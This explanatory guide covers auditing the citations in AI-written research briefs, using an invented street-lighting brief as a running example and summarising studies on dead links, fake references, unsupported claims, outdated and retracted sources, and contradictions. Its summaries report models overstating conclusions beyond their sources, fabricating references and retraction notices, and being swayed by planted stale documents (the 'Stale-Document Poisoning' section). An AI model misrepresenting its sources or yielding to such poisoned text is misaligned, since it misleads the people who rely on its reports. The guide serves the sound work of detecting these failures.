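The link check can also run while the assistant is writing. Rao and colleagues gave three models urlhealth as a tool and asked them 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The "under 1%" figure leaves out the UNKNOWN links, which were 10–20% of the total. If 11% of those were dead, as in the browser test, they would add one or two percentage points. The detailed results also put 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links in the two dead categories, four times the headline figure, perhaps because those results include links that the model proposed and later dropped. The improvement is large either way, but it depends on the model. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had rejected, so 7.5% of the links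 in its final answers still did not work.

The experiment measured only whether links opened. A model replacing a dead link may choose a live page that doesn't support the sentence, so the remaining checks have to run on the corrected text.

Newer assistants seem to invent few links. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compares the links that assistants cite with the links that their searches returned. All 6,790 links that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited were among its search results, as were 526 of the 534 from GPT-5.3's chat model. The share for ChatGPT was about 95%. An auditor who has the research record can make the same comparison almost instantly. A cited link that no search returned should be among the first that somebody opens, although it isn't necessarily invented, since the assistant may have followed it from another page.

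### Matching a reference to a real record

A reference with no link, or with a blocked one, still has a title, authors, a year and a place of publication. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, count a reference as real only if every field agrees with a published record:

S = C(title) × C(authors) × C(identifier) × C(venue) × C(year)

Each C is 1 if the field matches and 0 if it doesn't, so a single wrong field makes S zero. Titles must match strictly, but names can be written differently, and the year or venue can differ if a preprint later appeared in a journal.

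This definition of "fake" covers both an invented paper and a real one cited with an author missing. An audit should distinguish between them, because an invented paper leaves the claim with no source. KPMG's faulty reference to a Škoda page needs only a correction, because the page did support the text.

The program that Shi and colleagues built also starts with the checks that take the fewest resources. It looks first in a store of references that it has already verified, then searches the web, and turns to Google Scholar and publishers' records only if the reference is still unresolved. The first step looks risky because the program accepts a reference immediately if its similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.92, where 1 is identical. A real reference with one word of the title changed could well score that high, so exact matching would be safer.

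To test the program against other checkers, Shi and colleagues collected 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from real papers.

| Checker | Recall: faulty references flagged | Precision: flags that were right | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's program | 95.1% | 74.9% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 46.0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 21.0% | 48% |
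| GPTZero | 72.4% | 19.9% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 did far better at checking tidy references than messy ones. Shi and colleagues tested it on tidy database entries, some of which they had altered. It flagged none of the 3,586 correct entries, and its F1 was 0.955. On references from real papers, with their abbreviations and missing fields, its F1 was 0.331. A buyer should therefore test a checker on references as untidy as those in the briefs it will check.

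In these results, GPTZero's recall is far below the 99% that the company advertises. The results also include a false-alarm rate, which the company doesn't give. However, they come from the makers of a rival tool. It is also odd that GPTZero's recall is the same to three decimal places on two such different sets of references, and that the same is true of Gemini 3 Pro's.

Even the best checker in the table would raise more false alarms than true ones on a list with few faults. Suppose a brief has 100 references and three are faulty. The program would probably find all three, but it would also flag about five of the 97 correct ones:

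97 × 0.052 ≈ 5

A reviewer can quickly look up eight references by hand, so that is tolerable. At GPTZero's rate, the reviewer would have about 46 false alarms to clear.

Most of the sources in the invented brief, such as the town's asset register and the supplier's quotation, aren't in bibliographic databases. The auditor therefore has to compare each citation's title, publisher and date with those on the document itself.

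It is better still to stop the model from writing references at all. Sadeghi and Khajavi, in *Lab Notes*, describe a system at the research organisation FirstPrinciples that originally let a language model write the reference list of each physics report. Their checker, CiteVerify, found 12 problems in 725 references, including two invented references. They then had ordinary software assemble the list from stored records. The next set of reports had two minor problems in 907 references and no invented ones. This is the developers' own account of a single run, but the improvement is to be expected, since software that copies stored titles doesn't generate new ones.

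### A real source, but the wrong one

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example of a reference that passes every check so far. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model reported an efficacy of about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the article number it attached belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. To catch this, a program has to fetch the title listed under that number and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

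Jeong checked 4,863 citations that three models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) gave while answering open questions in biomedicine. Only 0.7% of the citations led to no record. Of the rest, 15.9% were judged not to support the claim when GLM-5.1 was the judge, and 10.6% when Claude Opus 4.7 was.

Jeong's abstract describes the 15.9% as citations that "link to the wrong paper", but the study measured something broader. The judge decided whether the cited paper's title and abstract supported the claim, so the figure also includes papers that the model meant to cite but misread. The figure also excludes the strongest models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Jeong asked them the same kind of questions but audited citations from only the other three models, and DeepSeek-V4 alone supplied 72% of the citations with a real record.

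The line between support and non-support is also uncertain. The 15.9% excludes another 47% of citations that GLM-5.1 rated as only *partly* supporting the claim. Of 50 citations chosen to include many doubtful ones, GLM-5.1 rejected 18, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 11, and a human reader without medical training rejected 6. The models may have been too strict, or the reader may have accepted papers because they were on the right subject. Jeong says only specialists can settle this. Reading abstracts instead of whole papers seems to matter less, since a second pass with the full text of 149 papers gave 16.1%.

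Jeong also reports two mistakes in early versions of the audit that anyone building a checker could repeat. When a database was too busy to answer, the first program recorded the reference as nonexistent, and so overstated the number of invented references more than tenfold. About 11% of the "claims" that reached the judge were fragments of references with no claim in them, and the judge marked these as unsupported by default.

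### Judging whether the source supports the claim

For the last check, the verifier receives the claim and the text of the cited source, and should use nothing else. DeepFact-Eval, by contrast, searches the wider literature. A prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026) forbids outside knowledge because a model might otherwise pass an irrelevant footnote when the claim matches what it learned in training. Under this prompt, the model splits the claim into its factual parts and looks for direct support for each.

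If a sentence cites several sources, the verifier has to consider them together as well as one by one. *Dr.Credit* gives the example of a sentence saying that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. One cited page gives the launch date and another gives the amount raised, so the pages support the whole sentence only when taken together.

CiteVerify classifies a cited source as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or providing insufficient evidence. It starts with the abstract and reads the full text only if the abstract isn't enough. Separating contradiction from insufficient evidence helps the reviewer because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while a claim with insufficient evidence may just need a better source.

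The verifier should also quote the passage behind its verdict, so that ordinary software can search the source for those exact words. This search catches invented quotations without anyone having to read the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a similar check of every quotation reported by the tools under test.

Here is how the check would go for claim 14, "A neighbouring town cut its street-lighting electricity by 60% after switching to LEDs."

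| Part of the claim | Passage in the invented energy report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The town switched to LEDs. | The town has replaced 60% of its lamps. | Partly true |
| Its street-lighting electricity fell. | Electricity use fell by 38%. | Supported |
| The fall was 60%. | Electricity use fell by 38%. | Contradicted |

A better verifier reads the sentence around the number to check what it measures. A program that only searched the report for "60%" would pass the claim even if the figure measured something else.

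Changing 60% to 38% could mislead the council in the other direction, because the neighbouring town still had its old lamps in 40% of its street lights. Replacing every lamp might save considerably more than 38%. The flag should therefore show the reviewer both passages from the report, and a person should do the rewording.

### How often citations fail this check

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited research reports, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of links worked. The eleven commercial models cited relevant pages 81–96% of the time, but the share of claims the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support even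 with web search, according to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, which puts its supported share, about 70%, in the same range.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that a model could make. When models searched more, the sources they cited gave less support to their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
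|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think that the models are overloaded with information and mix up what they have read. That is plausible, but a report based on two searches probably also makes fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support. For GPT-5.4, most of the fall comes in the first and last steps, with little change between 10 and 100 calls. The table doesn't give the number of citations in each row, and some rows may rest on very few (78.6% could be 11 out of 14), so the direction of the trend is more believable than its size.

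The 39–77% range has problems too, and several of them would make support look rarer than it is:

- A single model judged support, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing only 50–100 of its judgments.
- The judge gave a zero if the facts were absent from the source or if it was uncertain, so a page that loaded badly would count against the brief.
- The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the writer never meant it to cover.
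- It judged each source separately, so two pages that each supported half a sentence would both fail.

The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. It is unclear whether the support judge received the same shortened pages. The description of the support test mentions no limit, but the published outline of the program passes the same page text to both judges. If the limit applied, any fact that appeared only after the first 5,000 characters would count as unsupported. The limit could also explain part of the trend in the table, if longer searches lead to longer documents.

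The size of the test is uncertain as well. Onweller and colleagues say they used 130 questions, but the models' rates of producing a cited report, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, fit 30 questions and can't come from 130. All the authors work for PwC, which sells advice on AI, though it is hard to see which way that would bias a comparison of other companies' models.

### Errors by the judge

A follow-up from the same PwC group, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), shows how much citation checking depends on the model used as the judge. Leung, Lumer and colleagues altered about 60% of the cited claims in a report on 25 subjects. One altered claim describes the Taylor series, a tool of calculus, as a *finite* sum, while the cited textbook page defines it as infinite. Six models labelled the 624 pairs of claim and citation, and a human reviewer checked every label. Only 18.4%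 of the citations supported their claims. Eight models then tried to identify which citations did.

The judges rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims and nearly all of the most crudely altered ones. They were much worse at recognising sound citations, wrongly rejecting between 18% (GPT-5.4 mini) and 47% (the open model GPT-OSS-120B). Although the most expensive of the eight models cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, price made no clear difference. F1 for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the margins of error for all eight models overlapped.

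With a judge like that, the share of citations that it passes can be far from the share that are sound. If *p* is the share that the judge passes, *r* the share of sound citations that it rejects and *a* the share of unsound ones that it accepts, then the true share of sound citations is:

t = (p − a) / (1 − r − a)

In the first PwC study, the judge passed 47.7% of GPT-5.4's citations. For GPT-OSS-120B, *r* is 47%, and the published scores imply that *a* is about 2%. Had that model been the judge, the true share would be:

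t = (0.477 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.47 − 0.02) ≈ 90%

For GPT-5.4 mini, *r* is 18% and *a* works out to about 14%, which gives a true share of about 50%. So the same measurement could mean that half of GPT-5.4's citations are sound or that nearly all of them are. Error rates from a single, deliberately falsified report won't carry over exactly to ordinary reports, so this calculation can't correct the 39–77% range. But it does show why nobody should quote that range as a measured error rate of research assistants.

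Strict judges also give the reviewer more false alarms to check. If a brief has 100 cited claims and the sources support 90 of them, judges with these error rates would wrongly flag between 16 and 42 of the supported claims while catching at most ten real errors. An audit team can estimate *r* and *a* for its own verifier by having a person label a sample of citations, including some that the verifier passed.

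### Claims that go further than their sources

A yes-or-no verdict handles an overstated claim badly because the source supports part of it. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured overstatement in October 2026, on much newer models than the other studies. They picked out the main conclusions of each report. For each conclusion, one agent searched all the documents the report cites for supporting evidence, and another searched for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then compared the conclusion with all the evidence the agents found and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger than the evidence.

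| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, on the largest set of questions |
|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

These figures aren't comparable with the PwC figures because they cover only conclusions, where overreach is most likely. They are probably also somewhat high, because a human annotator who scored 73 of the conclusions without seeing the judge's scores agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Still, the problem clearly persists in newer models.

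One likely cause is that the models didn't open most of the pages they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on the extracts in the search results, which seldom include a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions had a much smaller effect.

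This check would matter for claim 14 even after somebody had corrected the number. "LEDs cut street-lighting electricity by 38%" has a source, but it covers only one town, which had replaced some of its lamps. An auditor with the research record can also see which cited pages the assistant never opened and send the claims that rest on them to the verifier first, though with an assistant like Sonnet 5 that would be nearly all the claims.

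## Finding outdated sources

Claim 22 of the invented brief cites the 2016 lighting guidance, which recommends full brightness all night. The claim passes every check that the source exists and supports it, but it is wrong in 2026 because the 2024 edition recommends dimming after midnight. Reading the cited page more carefully won't reveal this, because old documents rarely carry a notice that they have been replaced.

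The European Union corrects mistakes in its published acts through separate notices called corrigenda and leaves the original text online unchanged. The French version of Directive 2002/15/EC, on working time in road transport, originally required employers to keep records for at least one year, and a corrigendum changed this to two. Gracia (2026) points out in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* that anyone who checks the one-year claim against the original text will find the same error there.

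Searching more widely can make outdated sources harder to detect. Gracia found more than 100 passages of EU law still on the web in their uncorrected form, 91% of them outside the EU's own sites. A verifier that checks a claim by looking for other pages that agree with it could easily confirm the old version.

Assistants also tend to pick older sources. Experts who reviewed a medical research agent noticed that highly cited older studies sometimes overshadowed newer findings (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *DeepER-Med*). This happens partly because many search systems rank texts by similarity, and a replaced fact looks almost the same as its replacement. In Yadav (2026), *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, sentences that contradicted an original scored 0.81 for similarity to it, while restatements scored 0.80. The comparison covers only 98 pairs, and Yadav develops a product meant to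 solve the problem, but the result is easy to explain, since changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does.

### Four cases, four tests

The right test for whether a source is outdated depends on the kind of source. A rule such as "flag everything older than five years" would flag many sound sources and miss a newer paper that a journal retracted last month.

| Case | Example from the invented brief | Test |
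|---|---|---|
| An old source that still holds | Claim 6: most of the town's lamp posts are eight metres tall (survey, 1994) | Has anything happened since that would change the fact? |
| A figure with a newer edition | Claim 28: the town pays 14 cents a kilowatt-hour for street lighting (council accounts, 2023) | Is there a later edition, and how far has the figure moved? |
| Replaced guidance or law | Claim 22: guidance recommends full brightness all night (2016 edition) | Does the issuing body list a later version, or mark this one as withdrawn? |
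| A retracted paper | Claim 31: dimming streets does not increase accidents (journal article, 2019) | Does a retraction database list the article? |

Lamp posts stay the same height, so the 1994 survey is fine unless the town has replaced many of them. The electricity price can change, and the size of the change matters. A move from 14.0 to 14.1 cents would not affect the decision, but if the 2025 accounts gave 19 cents, every kilowatt-hour saved would be worth over a third more than the brief assumes, which could affect it.

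Guidance that has been replaced no longer applies, even if the new edition changed very little, but it is still a good source for what was recommended at the time. The claim "In 2018, national guidance recommended full brightness" is true, and the 2016 edition is the right source to cite for it. Putting a claim in the past tense doesn't make a retracted paper a reliable source, because its findings may never have been sound.

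### How one outdated document changes an answer

An outdated page can mislead a model even when the model would have answered correctly without it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 documented reversals, meaning questions whose correct answer has changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of the legal reversals is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades.

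They asked each question without any document, and kept only those that the model got right. Then they asked again with one short extract supporting the old answer. The poisoning rate is:

P = questions the model now gets wrong / questions it got right without the document

In the neutral version of the test, the extract contained only its year and the old recommendation. On medical questions, this extract overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document over any conflicting prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

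A model that gives the old answer under the second prompt is following instructions, so the neutral rates are the better measure of its judgment. The higher rates still matter for auditing because a verifier that may use only the cited source can't flag that source as outdated. Auditing therefore needs a separate check of whether sources are up to date.

Larger and newer models did not reliably have lower poisoning rates when the prompt told them to follow the document. Ahmed and colleagues seem to have tested GPT-5.5 in the same way.

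| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 gave the current answer to at least 92% of the questions in every field. But when given one outdated extract, it switched to a wrong answer on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly. The same happened with 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

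The test is harsher than ordinary research in one respect, because an assistant that runs many searches will often find the current document too. The Llama and Qwen models readily follow documents, whether or not they still apply. When given a current extract instead of an outdated one, they answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly.

### Dates and end dates

One might expect a model to notice that a 2015 guideline is old. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. The model saw the same old document, the same question and the same two possible answers twice. Only the date on which it was supposed to be answering changed, from before the reversal to after it. Their measure is:

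gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after its replacement

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In a second version, the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
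|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, switched in only 6 or 7 of the 50 reversals when given dates alone. Qwen switched in all 50 in both formats when the end of validity was stated, and Llama switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

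Once somebody has found out when a source stopped applying, a large model can identify it as outdated, because it only has to compare two dates. The model can't work out the end date from the publication year, so the audit should record both.

Gracia found a similar result with 59 corrections to EU law. When five models were shown the original and corrected passages side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each passage had its date and a label identifying which was the corrigendum, those four were right in 99–100% of cases, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, was right in only 65%.

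Asking a small model whether a document looks outdated is unreliable. In another test by Ahmed and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical extracts as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Labelling the outdated extracts correctly also didn't keep their errors out of its answers. When a separate prompt gave it those extracts and told it to follow them, it got 35 of 53 questions wrong that it could answer correctly without them.

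### Ranking newer documents higher

Another approach is to keep old documents away from the model by changing the search. Ahmed and colleagues built an index with one current and two outdated documents for each question, and ranked the documents by this score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions a replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. Suppose an index held only the two editions of the invented lighting guidance, with similarities of 0.80 for 2016 and 0.74 for 2024. Leaving out the small bonus, the scores would be:

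2016 edition: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40

2024 edition: 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.87

The newer edition scores much higher. But if the ministry had uploaded the 2016 edition again in 2025, and the index used upload dates, that edition would score 0.90 and the 2024 edition 0.37.

With correct dates, this ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. These gains are modest; GPT-4o's rate in law, for example, fell only from 70% to 61%. Without dates, the results ranged from a rate that fell by 4.0 points to one that rose by 1.1. With incorrect dates, the ranking never selected the current document.

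Even if every date is accurate, the newest document may be a consultation draft that isn't in force, and ranking by date would push down the lamp-post survey, which is old but still correct. Ranking by date is worth doing when the assistant searches, but each cited source still needs to be checked.

### The procedure, applied to claim 22

The check has four steps.

1. **Extract the dates.** For each source, record when it appeared, what period its data cover, and any date from which or until which it applies. These can differ by years, as when a 2026 report uses 2022 data. The dates should come from the document itself where possible, because a "last updated" line on a web page may refer to the whole site.
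2. **Search for successors and retractions.** Search the issuing body's site for the title without the year, then look for later documents that mention the old title near words such as "replaces" or "withdrawn". Some fields have registers that software can query. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, links acts to versions that include later corrections, and the EU's Publications Office records whether an act is in force. The RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards, lists known errors in them.
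3. **Compare the source's period with the claim's.** If the claim is about time *t*, the source applies only if valid from ≤ *t* < valid until. For a claim in the present tense, *t* is the date of the brief.
4. **Mark what the audit cannot date.** A page with no date gets "period not established". A source for which the search found no replacement gets "no successor found", with the date of the search. Neither label means that the source is current.

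Yadav's software is a useful model for the audit record. When a fact changes, the software keeps the old version and fills in three fields: valid from, valid to, and superseded by. The audit record for claim 22 could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | National guidance recommends full brightness all night on residential streets. |
| Time the claim is about | The present (2026) |
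| Source | National lighting guidance, 2016 edition |
| Valid from | 2016 |
| Valid to | 2024 |
| Superseded by | 2024 edition |
| Evidence for the end date | The 2024 edition states that it replaces the 2016 edition. |
| Verdict | The source supports the claim but no longer applies. |

The 2016 edition gives no end date, so reading it alone would leave the "valid to" field blank. The evidence for that date is in the edition's successor, which the brief never cites, so the result depends on the search in the second step.

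An assistant told to "update the source" might change 2016 to 2024 in the footnote without revising the sentence, which would turn an outdated claim into an unsupported one. The auditor should find and recheck claims that depend on claim 22, such as any electricity savings calculated on the assumption that every lamp burns at full brightness until dawn.

A person may have to decide which version of a law applies. A new act can leave older contracts or events under the old rules, in which case the old version is the right one to cite.

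### Retracted papers

A journal retracts an article by formally withdrawing it, usually because of errors, misconduct or faulty peer review. Retractions are uncommon. About two papers in 1,000 are now retracted each year, according to a researcher quoted in Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). The researcher regards this rate as a measure of clean-up, not of how much bad research remains. Checking for a retraction takes so little effort that it makes sense to do it for every cited article anyway.

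Models can't reliably identify retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access (GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B) the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile articles, all retracted before October 2023. The models classified 82–88% of them as not retracted. Their explanations suggest that they often only checked the abstract for a retraction notice. They seldom classified a sound paper as retracted, but when they did, their answers sometimes included a detailed, fabricated retraction notice.

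Tools that search the web or a paper database have a mixed record with retracted papers. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 test in which nine free tools were asked five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for research, didn't do so for any. When asked only for an overview of the topic, a test more relevant to briefs, Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning in two of the 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in eight.

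Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked chatbots about the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper but invented references in 82 of its answers. Each question described the finding of a particular paper, so ordinary research questions would probably bring up fewer retracted papers.

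Some developers have improved how their tools handle retracted papers, but the problem remains. MIT Technology Review tested four research tools in June 2025, in a report that beSpacific reposted. Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers, Elicit cited five, and none of the four tools flagged any retractions. Consensus has since added retraction data. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, a librarian who blogs as aarontay found that several tools, including web-based deep research modes, flagged one well-publicised retraction. But in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) describe asking ChatGPT in October 2026 for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017 and didn't mention the retraction.

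An automated check can look up each article's DOI in a database. The obvious one to start with is the Retraction Watch database. Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs, bought it in 2023 and made it free. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page, software can query the data directly or download the whole file, which curators update every working day. The file gives the date and reasons for each retraction and shows whether a journal later reinstated the paper. It also lists corrections and "expressions of concern" (journals' warnings about doubtful papers), but its coverage of these is less complete.

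No single database lists every retracted paper. In *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science*, Seboe and Sebö (2025) combined three databases and found 878 retracted papers in 131 medical journals.

| Database | Share of the 878 retracted papers |
|---|---|
| Retraction Watch | 92.8% |
| PubMed | 86.3% |
| Web of Science | 83.6% |

These shares somewhat overstate the databases' coverage, because the 878 exclude any retraction that all three missed. A broader comparison, *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Salami, McCumber and Schneider, 2024), found that its four sources disagreed about more than one in five of the 49,924 articles that at least one of them listed as retracted.

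Library catalogues and reference managers are even less dependable. Researchers looked up 441 retracted public health papers in 11 databases and similar resources, and fewer than half of the roughly 2,800 records they found showed the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’* (2024). Retractions can also show up late. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a post on the forum for the reference manager Zotero, a user describes a paper that its publisher marked as retracted in Crossref in December 2025, but that Zotero still didn't show as retracted at the end of March.

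A sensible check would therefore query both the publishers' notices in Crossref and the Retraction Watch data, add PubMed for medical papers, and flag an article if any of them lists it. It should do this even for PDFs that the user supplied, because a copy saved before the retraction lacks the notice. aarontay singles out such uploads as a blind spot.

The flag should include the reason for the retraction. Gracia examined the retraction notices for about 12,700 apparent matches between a training dataset and retracted papers. About 27% cited errors or unreliable results, but 10% cited duplicate publication, in which case the finding may be sound and available elsewhere. How the brief uses the paper also matters. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes counting a retracted paper as an error only when a text relies on it as support without a warning, so a brief about research fraud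 could still discuss one.

A finding can be outdated even if no database flags the paper that reported it. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control wears it out. A large study in 2016 found little support for it, but a failed replication doesn't normally lead to a retraction, so the earlier positive papers can remain in the literature unmarked. To catch cases like this, the audit has to include a search for later studies of the same question, just as it includes one for a later edition of the lighting guidance.

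## Finding contradictions

Claim 11 of the invented brief puts the cost of the new street lights at $2.1 million, and claim 36 puts it at $1.5 million. Both claims pass the checks described so far, so an auditor can find the contradiction only by comparing the brief's claims with each other.

| Fault | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|
| Two statements in the brief cannot both be true. | Each claim with the other claims on the same subject |
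| Sources disagree, but the brief reports only one side. | Each claim with each source separately, including sources that the brief doesn't cite |
| The conclusion does not follow from the brief's own evidence. | The conclusion with the claims it rests on |

*TVIR* (2026), a study of agents that write illustrated research reports, does not count conflicting statements as a contradiction if the report explains the difference. So a brief can reasonably include both prices if it includes the reason they differ.

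### Comparing claims in pairs

The basic method is to show a model two claims and ask whether the first entails the second (meaning that if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or does neither. The number of pairs among *n* claims is n(n − 1)/2:

40 × 39 / 2 = 780

300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850

False alarms are a bigger obstacle than time. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in workplace policies, and GPT-5.1 judged 490 pairs in 73 seconds with ten requests running at once. At that speed, the short brief's 780 pairs would take about two minutes and the long brief's 44,850 almost two hours. But if the model wrongly flagged just 1% of pairs, the auditor would get about eight false alarms from the short brief and about 450 from the long one.

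Grouping claims by subject removes most of the pairs, since a claim about the height of lamp posts is unlikely to contradict one about residents' complaints. If the 40 claims fall into five groups of eight, and the 300 claims into 15 groups of 20, the numbers become:

5 × (8 × 7 / 2) = 140

15 × (20 × 19 / 2) = 2,850

A program that groups claims by topic might put claim 11 under "costs" and claim 36 under "council budget", and then never compare them. It is safer to put a claim in every group where it might belong.

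Sami and colleagues avoided fixed groups by retrieving the 25 clauses most similar to each clause. For one set of policies with 1,755 clauses, this reduced the possible pairs from over 1.5 million to about 31,000. They also added a sentence of context to each clause before the search. In a university's regulations, this raised the share of planted contradictions that appeared in the top 20 results from 74% to 98%. In a local government's policies, the share rose only from 80% to 81%. Sami and colleagues mention only the larger gain in their conclusion.

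Context made more difference when the model checked the pairs for contradictions. Sami and colleagues planted 100 contradictions in the local government's policies. When GPT-5.1 was given each pair of clauses alone, it found 81 of them and raised 29 false alarms. When it was also given the five clauses before and after each clause, it found 76 and raised five false alarms. False alarms fell because the neighbouring text often contained an exception that reconciled the two rules. The false alarm count excludes flags that matched a planted clause with the wrong partner, so a reviewer might see more than five.

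A much smaller model trained specifically to judge entailment found 62 of the 100 and raised 41 false alarms. Combining such a model with a general language model gave the best balance of precision and recall in *LegalWiz* (2025), a test on synthetic legal documents.

A simpler method is to give a model the whole document and ask it to find contradictions. Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick found over 90% of the contradictions planted within single policies this way, but fewer than 14% of their flags were correct. Stronger models may do better. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all 120 contradictions planted in long stories, even when the conflicting passages were about 101,000 words apart, though these contradictions were conspicuous by the study's own account. Subtle contradictions seem to be harder to find than widely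 separated ones. In the local government's policies, the models' recall was 12–22 points lower for subtle contradictions than for obvious ones.

Whichever method the auditor uses, the flag should quote both contradictory sentences; otherwise the reviewer has to search for them. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests deleting the sentences already flagged and asking the model again. This improved the evidence that two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, extracted from documents of about 38 sentences.

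### Checking the figures

A model can detect that two numbers differ and still fail to flag a contradiction. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to compare passages that were often identical except for one name or number. In the cases it missed, the model typically identified the difference but dismissed it as immaterial. Numbers therefore need a separate check, starting with a table of every number in the brief.

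| Claim | What the figure measures | Value | Unit | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Street lights in the town | 4,200 | lights | March 2026 | Asset register |
| 11 | Cost of replacing all the lights | 2.1 million | dollars | May 2026 | Supplier's quotation |
| 12 | Cost of one new light, installed | 500 | dollars | May 2026 | Supplier's quotation |
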